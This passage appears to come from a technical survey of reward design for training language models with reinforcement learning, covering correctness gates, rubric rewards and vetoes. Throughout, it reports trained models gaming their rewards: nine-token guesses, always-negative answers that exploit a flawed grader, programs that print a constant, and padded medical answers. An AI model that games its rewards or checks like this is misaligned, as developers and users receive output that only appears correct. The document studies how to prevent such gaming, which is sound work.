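The length weight became more useful once the gate was in place. Lowering it from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of overlong responses. The gated weight only sets how much a correct answer gains by being short, so it no longer has to offset the ease of writing short, wrong answers.

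In a programming experiment, the researchers awarded the length point only if a program passed every test, but awarded another point for running without errors whether or not it passed. Under GDPO, adding this ungated point cut the share of faulty programs on the CodeContests benchmark from 13.2% to 2.5%, but the share of tests passed fell by 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points across all four benchmarks. Under GRPO, the share of tests passed rose on three of the four, so the ungated point did not consistently lower it. A program usually has to run without errors to pass its tests, so the two scores seldom conflict.

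### Choosing the score to trust

Li and colleagues developed a more general version, *Trust-Anchored Gating* (TAG). It selects one score as the *anchor* and awards the other scores only if the response earns the anchor. The developer does not have to say which score is primary.

The method trains a separate copy of the model on each score alone for 300 GRPO steps. It then measures how far each copy has drifted from the original and uses the score that caused the least drift as the anchor. The main training run starts from the original model and does not use the copies.

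To measure drift, each copy writes responses to 256 prompts kept out of training. The drift is

average of ln(p_copy / p_original) over every token the copy writes,

where the two probabilities are those that the copy and the original give to that token. This is the *reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence* per token. It is sensitive to shortcuts because a copy that has learned one writes it constantly, while the original would almost never have written it, so the ratio is large.

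The *forward* divergence, which averages over the original model's responses instead, would largely miss a shortcut. Suppose a copy produces a new kind of response 5% of the time and otherwise behaves like the original. The forward divergence cannot exceed −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, however strange the new responses are. Li and colleagues illustrate this with bell curves, placing the new responses six standard deviations from the old ones. The forward divergence is then 0.05 and the reverse divergence is 0.70.

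Correctness caused the least drift in all eight main comparisons, which covered two models and four auxiliary scores. The auxiliary scores caused 2.8 to 23 times as much drift. For Qwen3-4B, the drift was 4.18 for brevity and 1.01 for correctness. Selecting by forward divergence would have led to brevity instead, because the forward divergence was 0.15 for brevity and 0.68 for correctness.

The method relies on shortcuts being rare before training. In the two-action model, a copy that has fully learned one action has a drift of −ln p, where p is that action's starting probability. If the auxiliary action starts at 5% and the primary action at 45%, the drifts are 3.0 and 0.8, and the method selects the primary score. If the auxiliary action starts at 60% and the primary action at 10%, the drifts are 0.5 and 2.3, and the method selects the auxiliary score.

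One experiment came close to this second situation and still turned out well. About 64% of the programs that the untrained Qwen3-1.7B wrote already earned an auxiliary score for finishing within 3 milliseconds, yet training on that score caused 16 times as much drift as training on correctness. The trained copy presumably settled on a particular trivial program that the untrained model rarely wrote. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift does not guarantee agreement with what developers want. A developer who already knows which score is primary can skip the selection, which takes one short training run per score.

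### The gate and its guarantee

If c is the anchor and s₁ to s_K are the other scores, the TAG reward is

R = c × (1 + λ₁s₁ + … + λ_K s_K) / (1 + λ₁ + … + λ_K).

The gating weights λ are zero or positive, and the denominator keeps the reward between 0 and 1. With one auxiliary score and λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0, a correct answer without the auxiliary score earns 0.5, and a correct answer with it earns 1. These rewards are half those given by the prerequisite gate c(1 + s), so the two have the same effect in GRPO.

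The average rewards in the two-action model are also half those under c(1 + s). With a compatibility of 0.1 and a success rate of 0.9, the primary action earns 0.505 and the auxiliary action 0.10.

Theorem 2 of Li and colleagues is the counterpart of their Theorem 1, which covers symmetric rewards. If the anchor is the primary score, the compatibility is below 1 and the success rate is above 0, GRPO's average update drives the probability of the primary action to 1. This holds for every positive λ, and also for Dr. GRPO, under the same conditions on group size, learning rate and starting policy as Theorem 1.

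The proof uses the same coupling as before. Unless both actions earn both scores, the auxiliary action now earns nothing, while the primary action earns 1/(1 + λ) with probability ρ. The primary action therefore never earns less and sometimes earns more, so its average advantage is higher under any current policy. A response that earns only the auxiliary score receives the lowest possible reward, so its advantage can never be positive.

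The guarantee holds however hard the problem is, as long as the policy sometimes succeeds. Adding the auxiliary reward with a small weight does not give this guarantee, because GRPO cancels the weight in groups without a correct answer. The weight in a gated reward also cancels in many groups, but this does no harm. The weight affects the advantages only if a group contains both a correct answer with the auxiliary score and a correct answer without it.

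From the same starting point as before (50% null, 5% auxiliary and 45% primary), the gated policy reaches a 99% probability of the primary action after 395 updates, far fewer than the auxiliary action needed under the sum. Convergence can still be very slow if success is rare and nearly all successes earn both scores. With a success rate of 0.1, a compatibility of 0.95 and λ = 0.5, convergence takes about 1.2 million updates from a start that favours the auxiliary action.

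### Mathematics with brevity and negative answers

The experiments pair correctness with four auxiliary scores, chosen so that the researchers knew beforehand how often a correct response could earn them.

| Task | Auxiliary score | Can a correct response earn it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Fewer than 200 tokens | Yes |
| Mathematics | Negative final answer | On about 5% of problems |
| Programming | Running time under 60 ms | Yes |
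| Programming | Running time under 3 ms | No |

Rewarding negative answers imitates a flaw in a grader, and the 3-millisecond limit rewards programs that exit immediately. Each mathematics run lasted 500 steps, with responses of at most 512 tokens. The main measure, on 1,498 problems kept out of training, is *pass@4*, the share of problems for which at least one of four sampled answers is correct. The results for Qwen3-4B follow.

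| Reward | Pass@4 with brevity | Tokens per response | Pass@4 with negative answers | Share of negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 | 0.5% |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 | 3.9% |
| Sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 | 100% |
| Weighted sum (0.9 and 0.1) | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 | 4.1% |
| Separate normalisation | 0.217 | 9 | 0.021 | 100% |
| Lagrange multiplier | 0.222 | 9 | 0.040 | 91.9% |
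| Minimum | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 | 76.1% |
| TAG | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 | 4.1% |

With the brevity score, every method except the gate reduced the model to answers of nine tokens. The gated model's responses were 44% shorter than those of the model trained on correctness alone, but its pass@4 was about five points lower and its single-attempt accuracy was 43.8%, compared with 50.3%. The untrained model scores poorly because the 512-token limit cuts off most of its solutions, so part of what the model learned in every successful run was to finish within the limit.

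With the negative-answer score, the weighted sum was safe for Qwen3-4B, but it lowered the smaller Qwen3-1.7B's pass@4 to 0.040. The gate reached 0.494 on the smaller model, compared with 0.481 for rewarding correctness alone. With the brevity score, the gate reached 0.453 and shortened responses by a third.

The Lagrange multiplier failed even though its brevity reward was temporary. The constraint required half the responses to be short. Once more than half were, the multiplier shrank to zero within about twenty steps, and training continued on correctness alone, but the model kept answering in nine tokens. Removing a bad incentive may therefore not reverse a collapse it has already caused, which is a reason to gate the reward from the first step.

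The gate stops rewarding short, wrong answers, but the policy still writes them. After training on correctness alone, about 7% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses were short and wrong, compared with 39% after gated training. A policy commits to an amount of working before its answer is known to be right or wrong, so a habit that earns reward on problems it can solve spreads to those it can't.

The exact value of the gating weight λ mattered little. As λ rose from 0.25 to 4, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy stayed between 25.4% and 28.2%, compared with 31.0% when only correctness was rewarded and 11.9% when the rewards were summed.

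Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with rewards for correctness, brevity and negative answers together. When the rewards were summed, the model learned first to be brief and then to answer with negative numbers, and its accuracy ended at 1.8%. The gated model kept an accuracy of 45.2% and answered with a negative number only 4.2% of the time, so the gate let the model learn brevity, which was compatible with correctness, and mostly prevented it from learning to give negative answers.

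### Larger models, another family and programming

With a 4,096-token limit, Qwen3-30B-A3B reached 70.8% accuracy when trained on correctness alone. Adding the negative-answer score gave 71.1% with the gate and 4.4% with the sum. Adding brevity instead gave a much smaller gap, with 66.3% for the gate and 57.9% for the sum. The run that summed correctness and brevity collapsed to nine-token answers early on, then recovered and oscillated.

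The gate's results were least favourable on two models from Meta's Llama family. With negative answers, it matched training on correctness alone, and every alternative collapsed. With a brevity score for responses under 128 tokens, however, the gate's accuracy was 65.7% for Llama-3.2-3B and 62.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 76.6% for both after training on correctness alone. The Lagrange multiplier also kept both models above 60% here, so the gate had little or no advantage over it. Every method that shortened the Llama models' responses reduced their accuracy, perhaps because 128 tokens leave little room for working.

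A collapse can also be hard to see in the accuracy figures. On one set of problems, Llama-3.2-3B scored 20.1% after correctness training. The model trained on the sum of the rewards scored 17.2%, even though it answered in about eight tokens, and the gated model scored 17.9%.

For programming, the researchers kept problems whose human-written solution took at least 10 milliseconds on a large input. They trained on 3,741 of these and tested on 185. The results for Qwen3-4B resemble those for mathematics.

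| Reward | Pass@4 with speed | Average running time | Pass@4 with 3 ms limit | Programs under 3 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.459 | 383 ms | 0.459 | 29.7% |
| Correctness only | 0.593 | 486 ms | 0.593 | 25.5% |
| Sum | 0.350 | 63 ms | 0.108 | 91.4% |
| Separate normalisation | 0.372 | 49 ms | 0.123 | 88.6% |
| TAG | 0.595 | 434 ms | 0.585 | 27.7% |

On one problem, the model trained on the sum of the rewards wrote a program that printed a constant without reading its input. The gated model replaced a quadratic-time loop with a single pass through the data.

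The gate improved speed only modestly. Programs ran 11% faster on average than after correctness training, and the share that were correct and faster than the human solution rose from 16.4% to 21.5%. For Qwen3-1.7B, this share did not rise (10.3% before, 9.9% after), although average running time fell by 14%. The gate reliably protected correctness in these experiments, but the auxiliary score improved only as far as the model could find responses that earned both rewards.

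### Why the minimum also collapsed

The minimum never rewards a short, wrong answer, so Theorem 1 does not apply to it. Qwen3-4B still ended up guessing in nine tokens, with a pass@4 of 0.219.

However, the minimum gives a long, correct solution of 300 tokens the same zero reward as a wrong answer, so training does nothing to preserve the working. A short guess gets the full point whenever it is right, which was 20.5% of the time by the end of training.

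The model trained on correctness alone got 50.3% of its answers right, but only 11.8% were both right and short. The minimum would therefore give it an average reward of 0.118, below the guessing model's 0.205. The gate gives half a point for a long, correct answer, so the model trained on correctness would average 0.31 and correctly rank above the guessing model, which would still average 0.205.

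The gated model would have earned more under the minimum than the model trained on that rule, because 33.2% of its answers were both correct and short. Guessing was therefore not the best available policy even under the minimum. Training with the minimum seems to have become stuck because a long solution earns nothing, and shortening it earns nothing until it falls below the limit. The plain sum does reward guessing more, giving an average of 1.21 points to the model trained on it, which gives nine-token answers, and 1.14 to the gated model.

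Whether training gets stuck presumably depends on how easily the model finds short, correct solutions. The Llama models already solved about half of their problems before training. When trained with the minimum, they kept an accuracy of 55% to 62% by reasoning within the 128-token limit.

When the other reward is for negative answers, the minimum can be above zero only on the 5% of problems whose correct answer is negative. On the rest, every response earns zero, so a habit of answering with negative numbers does not reduce the reward. Qwen3-4B acquired that habit. Qwen3-1.7B didn't, but it learned less than when it was rewarded for correctness alone, reaching a pass@4 of 0.387 instead of 0.481.

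### A search agent with a smooth gate

The primary score in Verma's search agent is a graded one, the F1 score, which measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The first version of the reward added the other four weighted components to this score.

At step 500, about 26.8% of the agent's answers to questions kept out of training exactly matched the reference. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50 and about 88% of answers were grounded in the retrieved text, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. At step 1,302, the run collapsed, with responses running into the length limit. Verma doubled the limit and the collapse recurred at step 1,416, so he concluded that the form of the reward was the problem.

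He replaced the sum with

R = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (grounding − cost − redundancy − invalid actions),

where each term in the last bracket has its own weight and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The factor F1 × σ(F1) is 0 for an answer with no overlap, 0.31 for an F1 score of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer.

One reason to prefer a smooth gate over a hard one is that partly correct answers still get some credit for good behaviour, which gives GRPO more differences in reward to learn from. Verma argues instead that a hard gate would make updates unstable because its gradient jumps at the threshold, but this doesn't apply because GRPO does not differentiate the reward.

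This smoothness weakens the protection. A half-right answer can still earn 43% of the auxiliary credit available to a perfect one. If the auxiliary terms could add up to 1, an answer with an F1 score of 0.7 and ideal behaviour would score 1.17, more than a perfect answer with no auxiliary credit.

Gating the penalties also means that an answer with an F1 score of 0 gets a reward of 0 no matter how many redundant searches preceded it. The reward therefore discourages redundant searches only when the answer is at least partly right.

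Verma then removed parts of the design to see which mattered. Training on the F1 score alone collapsed, with the agent making far too many searches, and he stopped the run at about step 600. Training on the ungated sum did not collapse but did worse than training on the gated reward. A gated run without Clip-Cov, a technique that keeps the policy's choices varied, did not collapse either but was unstable. He ranks a version with a constant gate as the worst of the four. This is hard to reconcile with the milder result for the ungated sum, since a constant gate would only rescale the auxiliary terms.

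Training on the original sum had collapsed, but the later ungated run survived, so something in the later design other than the gate, probably Clip-Cov, must have prevented a second collapse. Verma concludes from these runs that gating improved the quality of training rather than preventing collapse.

The collapse when training on F1 alone also differs from the results of Li and colleagues, whose models trained steadily on correctness alone. Verma attributes the collapse to too little variation in the reward. When all the answers in a group have the same F1 score, the model can't learn from that score, but the gated terms can still distinguish between answers that are at least partly right.

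The evidence for the individual auxiliary terms is incomplete. The run without the grounding term ran out of memory at about step 618, Verma paused the run without the cost term at about step 250, and he had not yet started the run without the redundancy term. His table of these experiments also gives verdicts such as "survives but worse" instead of scores.

His absolute results are also uncertain. Two evaluations of his best agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average accuracies of 30.8% and 23.1%. He lists possible causes, such as differences in the data, the checkpoint or the way a program extracted the answer, but doesn't resolve the difference. The agent ranked first in both evaluations.

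### Shorter reasoning without a penalty for failure

Methods for shortening a model's reasoning often include a correctness gate. *Think Right* (2025), for example, adapts the length of the reasoning to the problem's difficulty and gives its length reward only if the final answer is correct.

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ETR*, reward the way a model's uncertainty changes as it reasons. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token, which is high when many tokens seem about equally likely. If Hₜ is the entropy at reasoning step t, the entropy reward adds up a running trend:

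Sₜ = 0.9 Sₜ₋₁ + (Hₜ₋₁ − Hₜ), with S₁ = 0.

Earlier reductions earn more reward because they carry over into later steps. In a three-step solution, a reduction of 1 at the second step earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, while the same reduction at the third step earns 1.

A wrong answer receives −1, and a correct answer receives 1 plus a weight λ times the entropy reward. The entropy reward therefore affects only how correct answers rank against each other, as long as the weighted term stays above −2. If a correct solution became much more uncertain as it went on, the term could fall below −2, and the solution would then rank below a wrong one.

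| Model | Accuracy before and after | Tokens before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 58.1% → 68.0% | 8,500 → 2,800 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.5% → 77.1% | 8,700 → 4,400 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0% → 79.1% | 8,900 → 5,100 |

These are averages over four benchmarks. When Xiong and colleagues removed the correctness reward and kept the entropy reward, the first model's accuracy on AIME fell from 43.3% before training to 23.3%, whereas the full method raised it to 56.7%. This shows that the entropy reward needs a correctness reward beside it, but not that the gate is necessary, because they did not test a plain sum of the two.

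Some of the gain in accuracy may also come from answers fitting within the 16,384-token limit. *GDPO* reports an AIME accuracy of 55.4% for what appears to be the same untrained model with a 32,000-token limit, close to the full method's 56.7%. The two evaluations sampled answers differently, so the comparison is approximate.

Gates of this kind need not cover every score. *StructReward* (2026) trains models to reason about images and text with a reward of

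0.10 × format + 0.25 × correct + 0.75 × correct × steps × (1 + 0.15 × consistency).

The steps score measures agreement with a reference solution, and the consistency score checks that the last step matches the final answer. A wrong answer can receive at most 0.10, for its format, while a correct one can receive up to 1.21. However, if every answer in a group is wrong, only the format score varies, and GRPO's standardisation would give a 0.10 difference the same weight as a difference of a full point.

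Leaving the format reward outside the gate is reasonable if following the format does not make the task harder. A program often cannot find the answer without that format. Verma similarly advises that, for agents that use websites, efficiency rewards should depend on success, but penalties for invalid tool calls, unsafe actions and repeated actions should apply even when the task fails.

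## Vetoes and joint criteria in rewards from language-model judges

No program can check whether medical advice suits the patient or whether an essay stays on its subject, so a gate on such a task depends on a learned judge's verdict, which may be wrong. The way a reward combines the verdicts can also determine whether training helps, even with the same criteria and judge.

### A rubric that made medical answers worse

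The clearest case comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with an additive rubric. A judge marked roughly 30 criteria per question.

They then evaluated the policy in two ways. *Coverage* is its score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, each with a detailed rubric much like those used in training. *Appropriateness* is its score on physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both. Its agreement with physicians' verdicts, measured by balanced F1, was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician.

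Averaged over three runs, training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. To the message "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was to avoid burying the referral in verbose text. When the researchers repeated the runs, most of the drop in appropriateness came early, from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps.

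Two judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 66% of the pairs where it had a consistent preference, and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%.

### Testing the reward before training

The researchers also tested what earned reward, without training a model. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions and scored them again under three rewards. The first was the additive rubric. The second used the same criteria, word for word, but gave credit for a group of criteria only if the answer met all of them. The third was ProRubric, the researchers' remedy, which also rewrites each group as a single description. The table gives the change in reward, out of 100.

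| Edit | Additive | Regrouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Paraphrasing alone changed each reward by about a point, so only larger changes are meaningful. Under the additive rubric, an answer that lost its key recommendation and gained one extra term would have scored about six points higher. The unnecessary test did not lower the score because no criterion prohibited it.

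Regrouping removed the reward for naming an item, and ProRubric penalised the needless test. But neither heavily penalised deleting the key recommendation, which is what a gate most needs to do. This is probably because the untrained model's answers already failed most groups, so the deletion could lower their scores only slightly.

### Criteria that count only together

ProRubric divides each checklist into two to five *dimensions* that follow the stages of a clinical protocol, such as ruling out emergencies, planning tests and deciding where the patient should go. Let qᵢ be 1 if a response complies with criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, and let wᵢ be the criterion's weight. For a criterion that describes a fault, complying means avoiding the fault. Dimension k then has the score and weight

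S_k = product of qᵢ over its criteria, W_k = sum of |wᵢ| over its criteria,

and the reward is

R = (W₁S₁ + … + W_K S_K) / (W₁ + … + W_K).

A dimension pays in full if the response complies with every criterion in it, and otherwise pays nothing.

Suppose the policy complies with criterion i with probability pᵢ, independently of the other criteria. The average reward then rises with pᵢ at the rate

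∂E[R]/∂pᵢ = W_k / (W₁ + … + W_K) × (product of pⱼ over the other criteria in dimension k),

which is the derivative of a product again, with probabilities in place of scores. Take a dimension that carries a quarter of the total weight and has two equally weighted criteria, a correct decision about urgency and a reminder to drink water. The policy gets the decision right 20% of the time and gives the reminder 90% of the time. In an additive rubric, both criteria pay at a rate of 0.125. Under the joint rule, the reminder pays 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 and the decision pays 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, so the policy gains most from improving the harder one.

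The advantage can disappear with more criteria. In a dimension of eight equally weighted criteria, the additive rate is an eighth (12.5%) of the dimension's weight. If the policy complies with each of the other seven 80% of the time, the joint rate is 0.8⁷, or 21% of that weight. At 70% compliance it falls to 8%, so the joint rule rewards improvement on any criterion, including the critical one, less than the sum does.

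Grouped criteria also can't penalise a fault that none of them mentions. ProRubric therefore ends each dimension's description with a *failure clause*, a condition that sets the dimension's score to zero regardless of the rest of the answer. For one training question, from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric turned 32 criteria with a total weight of 233 into four dimensions.

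| Dimension | Weight | Some conditions for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency recognition | 59 | Treats the situation as non-urgent, or omits advice not to eat or drink |
| Possible causes | 118 | Gives only harmless explanations, or a definite diagnosis |
| Expected tests | 36 | Omits scans of both painful regions |
| Clear communication | 20 | Leaves jargon unexplained |

As the criterion is worded, an answer that sends the patient to hospital at once but doesn't mention food and drink loses all 59 points. Because the reward still adds the dimensions together, an answer that treats the accident as non-urgent could in principle earn the other 174 points, or 75% of the total.

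A language model writes the dimensions once, before training. The judge then reads each description and returns a single verdict, so no program multiplies separate scores. Whether all the criteria must be met at once depends on how the judge applies the text.

With this reward, Qwen3-4B scored 35.0 on coverage and 36.8 on appropriateness, compared with 32.1 and 26.0 with the additive rubric. Appropriateness was higher in all three pairs of runs, by 7.7 to 15.5 points. The larger Qwen3-8B scored 45.8 on appropriateness, compared with 29.5. The reply about the baby's fever was half as long and met both of the physicians' criteria.

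### Length, weights and other explanations

The researchers tested several other explanations for the failure by changing one part of the training at a time. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, with the average answer length in characters.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Additive | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Additive, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
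| Additive, critical criteria weighted threefold | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Additive, strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria, regrouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly changed their appropriateness, so length alone does not explain the loss. Reweighting the criteria didn't help either, even though it also gave formatting no weight and penalised needless tests.

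Regrouping the criteria without changing a word recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, or about a third. Because the criteria and the judge were the same, this is the strongest evidence that adding up the scores caused part of the loss. Another grader, GPT-5.6-luna, gave lower scores throughout but a similar order, with 33.7 for the untrained model, 14.4 for the additive rubric, 20.3 for ProRubric and 22.4 for the word-for-word regrouping. By its scores, rewriting the criteria gave no gain beyond regrouping them.

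A KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from the original model. With the additive rubric, a strong penalty (a coefficient of 0.04) restored most of the lost appropriateness but removed two thirds of the gain in coverage, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* concludes that the penalty works only by stopping the policy from learning. That conclusion seems too harsh when the penalty is combined with ProRubric. With a coefficient of 0.01, ProRubric reached an appropriateness of 48.0 and a coverage of 30.5, while the additive rubric reached 27.9 and 27.7. A developer who wants modest gains without much damage might prefer the ProRubric policy with this penalty to any in the table.

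A single overall score matched ProRubric without requiring any criterion to hold, which complicates the case for gates. In that run, the judge read the whole checklist and returned one mark from 1 to 10, a method that Gunjal and colleagues had also tried. A variant of ProRubric that gave partial credit within each dimension did about as well, with 36.3 for appropriateness and 35.1 for coverage. The researchers therefore do not claim that an all-or-nothing rule is better. The experiments support the weaker conclusion that a reward should not add a fixed number of points for each small criterion.

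The failure clauses had little detectable effect in the experiment. Removing them lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5, which is within the variation between runs. However, the removal was incomplete because it caught only sentences with certain phrases. Merging all the dimensions into one left appropriateness at 36.9 and reduced coverage to 33.5. In about two thirds of the groups, every response then received the same reward, so those groups provided no training signal for GRPO.

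The failure also came partly from what the checklist left out. One added criterion in every rubric tested whether the answer addresses the question, stays in scope and suits the person asking. It raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as regrouping did, even though the reward remained a sum. The same addition raised ProRubric from 36.8 to 43.1. The comparison favours the new criterion because it closely resembles what the physicians' criteria test, but it suggests that regrouping and better criteria help in different ways.

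### Where ProRubric stops helping

Even with ProRubric, training lowered appropriateness by 17 points and more than tripled the length of the answers. They grew longer because the reward adds the dimensions together, and more material can complete more of them. ProRubric may even reward such material more than the additive rubric does. In a test on 35 medical answers, appending substantial content raised the additive reward by 41.4 points and ProRubric's by 48.8.

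Whether the ProRubric policy is better overall than the untrained model depends on the judge. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 33% of the pairs on which it had a consistent preference, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 80%.

Supervised fine-tuning matched ProRubric on HealthBench and beat it on appropriateness, scoring 66.3. The researchers trained the same model to imitate example answers, each the best of six by rubric score. Selecting answers this way evidently did less harm than training on the rubric score for 300 steps. But fine-tuning damaged other abilities. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it lowered the larger model's score from 42.9 to 31.0, while ProRubric raised it to 50.0.

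The researchers repeated the main comparison in three other subjects, using four general criteria for appropriateness, such as whether the answer avoids unnecessary material. The table shows the change relative to the untrained Qwen3-4B.

| Subject | Additive | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

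The additive rubric did no harm on writing tasks, and the researchers don't know why. They attribute the differences in the other domains partly to the criteria. A policy can easily satisfy many medical criteria just by mentioning something. Science criteria more often require a derivation, and naming an item left the reward unchanged for 195 of 300 science answers. The science policy's answers became less appropriate because it added correct material that nobody had requested.

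Word-for-word regrouping worked about as well as ProRubric in dialogue but recovered little in science, where combining long technical requirements may have given the judge too much to assess at once. The judges also disagreed about whether the additive rubric had harmed the science answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the trained policy's answer in 262 of 300 pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna chose it in only 15. The trained answers were more complete but less focused, and the two judges apparently weigh those qualities differently.

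On ResearchQA, a benchmark that rewards exhaustive coverage of the scholarly literature, ProRubric scored 61.1, slightly below the additive rubric's 62.9. Rewarding complete groups works better for tasks that depend on a decision than for tasks that call for a long list.

### Vetoes against known exploits

Unlike a failure clause, which cancels one dimension, a veto cancels the whole reward, so it suits faults that no other quality should excuse. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a veto against exploits that appear during training, and cites *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) as an earlier example of a veto-style reward.

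At each training step, CARE takes the highest-scoring response to a prompt and compares it with an *anchor*, here a good answer that GPT-4.1 wrote in advance. A judge decides whether the response satisfies each criterion as genuinely as the anchor does. If it doesn't, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a *resist* criterion that prohibits the exploit. In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric required only "a script". The policy returned Python code, so CARE added a criterion requiring a broadcast script, not a program.

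Let r be the share of all criteria that a response satisfies. The reward with the veto is

R = r × (product of the resist scores),

where each resist score is 1 if the response avoids the exploit and 0 if it doesn't. Consider a rubric with nine ordinary criteria and one resist criterion. By simple averaging, the Python script could satisfy the nine and earn 0.9, while a genuine broadcast script that misses two ordinary criteria earns 0.8. With the veto, the Python script earns nothing.

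*CARE* is one of the few studies to test the veto separately. The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B-Base, and higher scores are better. Arena-Hard measures performance on difficult user requests, and InfoBench and FollowBench measure instruction following.

| Training | Arena-Hard | InfoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | 2.0 | 81.2 | 62.8 |
| Resist criteria, averaged | 3.4 | 80.8 | 63.4 |
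| Resist criteria, veto | 5.3 | 82.9 | 64.4 |
| Resist criteria, veto, no anchors | 4.4 | 77.4 | 59.3 |

The veto improved all three scores over averaging, but only by one or two points, and the table gives a single figure for each variant, with no measure of variation between runs. In the last row, where the judge had no anchors to compare against, it identified exploits badly, and training with the veto did worse on two of the three benchmarks than training on the fixed rubric. Human reviewers agreed with 99.1% of the judge's decisions when it had an anchor and with 67.1% when it didn't. Li, Song and colleagues note that a veto amplifies a wrongly specified criterion, because one mistaken verdict cancels the rest of a response's score.

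A veto also needs care when the remaining reward can be negative. If a preference model gives an image −0.8, multiplying by zero raises its reward to 0, so a bad image would benefit from containing an exploit. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) avoids this with a one-sided veto:

R = z − v × max(z, 0),

where z is the preference reward and v is 1 if a detector finds a known exploit and 0 otherwise. With an exploit, an image with z = 1.2 drops to 0 and one with z = −0.8 stays at −0.8. The detectors never add points, so the policy can't earn reward merely by satisfying them.

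Some vetoes cover only part of the reward. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V-Rubrics*, train a model to answer questions about images with the reward

R = αA + (1 − α)B,

where A is 1 for a correct final answer, B is the weighted share of rubric criteria met, and α sets the balance. If the judge finds that a response fell into a listed pitfall, such as describing an object that isn't in the image, the response loses credit for both terms. A separate format reward remains. The ablations that Tian and colleagues emphasise concern how to distribute credit over the response, so they don't show what the veto contributes.

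Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) limit the effect of a broken rule further in *RUBAS*, which trains agents to use tools safely. An agent that breaks a strict rule loses credit only in the dimension that rule belongs to, such as the choice of tools or the helpfulness of the reply, and can still earn credit in the others. ProRubric's failure clauses also allow this, but in *RUBAS* programs make nearly all of the checks.

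### Essential criteria first

A veto list has to name each fault. The alternative is to name what a good response must contain and withhold all credit until it does. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, do this for questions about images. Their rubrics label each criterion as essential or additional, and the reward is

R = m × f × (w₁s₁ + … + w_K s_K).

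The factor f is 0 if the response has a serious formatting fault, such as endless repetition, and 1 otherwise. The *mask* m is 1 if every essential criterion scores at least 0.5 and at most one scores below 1. Otherwise it is 0. A response therefore loses its credit if it falls even slightly short on two essential criteria.

This mask is stricter than the prerequisite gate in Trust-Anchored Gating because it requires several scores to pass at once, rather than one designated score. It also combines program checks with a language model's judgments. For about 61% of the criteria in the judge's training data, a language model extracts a value from the response and a program compares it with the answer. For the rest, the model judges the response directly.

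The mask interacts oddly with the way Yu and colleagues rescale scores. They stretch each criterion's scores within a group of responses, so that small differences count for more. The new range is 0.5 to 1 if all the scores are above a threshold, and 0 to 0.5 if all are below it.

Suppose one response scores 0.99 on two essential criteria and another scores 0.98 on both. After stretching, the first has 1 and 1, and the second has 0.5 and 0.5, so the mask removes all credit from a nearly perfect response. The opposite can happen in a weak group with a single essential criterion. If the best response scores 0.2 and the worst 0.1, stretching raises the best to 0.5, which is enough to pass the gate even though the response failed the requirement.

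The complete method raised Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B's average over 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points, depending on the training data, compared with rewarding correct final answers alone. The two methods differ in their criteria, scoring and mask, and the study's ablations concern the judge, so the mask's share of the gain is unknown.

A stricter rule gives reward only when every criterion is met. *AdvancedIF* (2025) compares three rewards for following complicated instructions, all using a judge to check the criteria. Training with an all-or-nothing reward led to a score of 58.1 on the paper's benchmark, compared with 53.6 for the share of criteria met and 55.7 for the average of the two. This is direct evidence for a joint rule, but the benchmark's scoring also emphasises meeting every requirement, which gave the all-or-nothing reward an advantage. *AdvancedIF* also suggests that partial credit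 may let more of the judge's errors on individual criteria into the reward.

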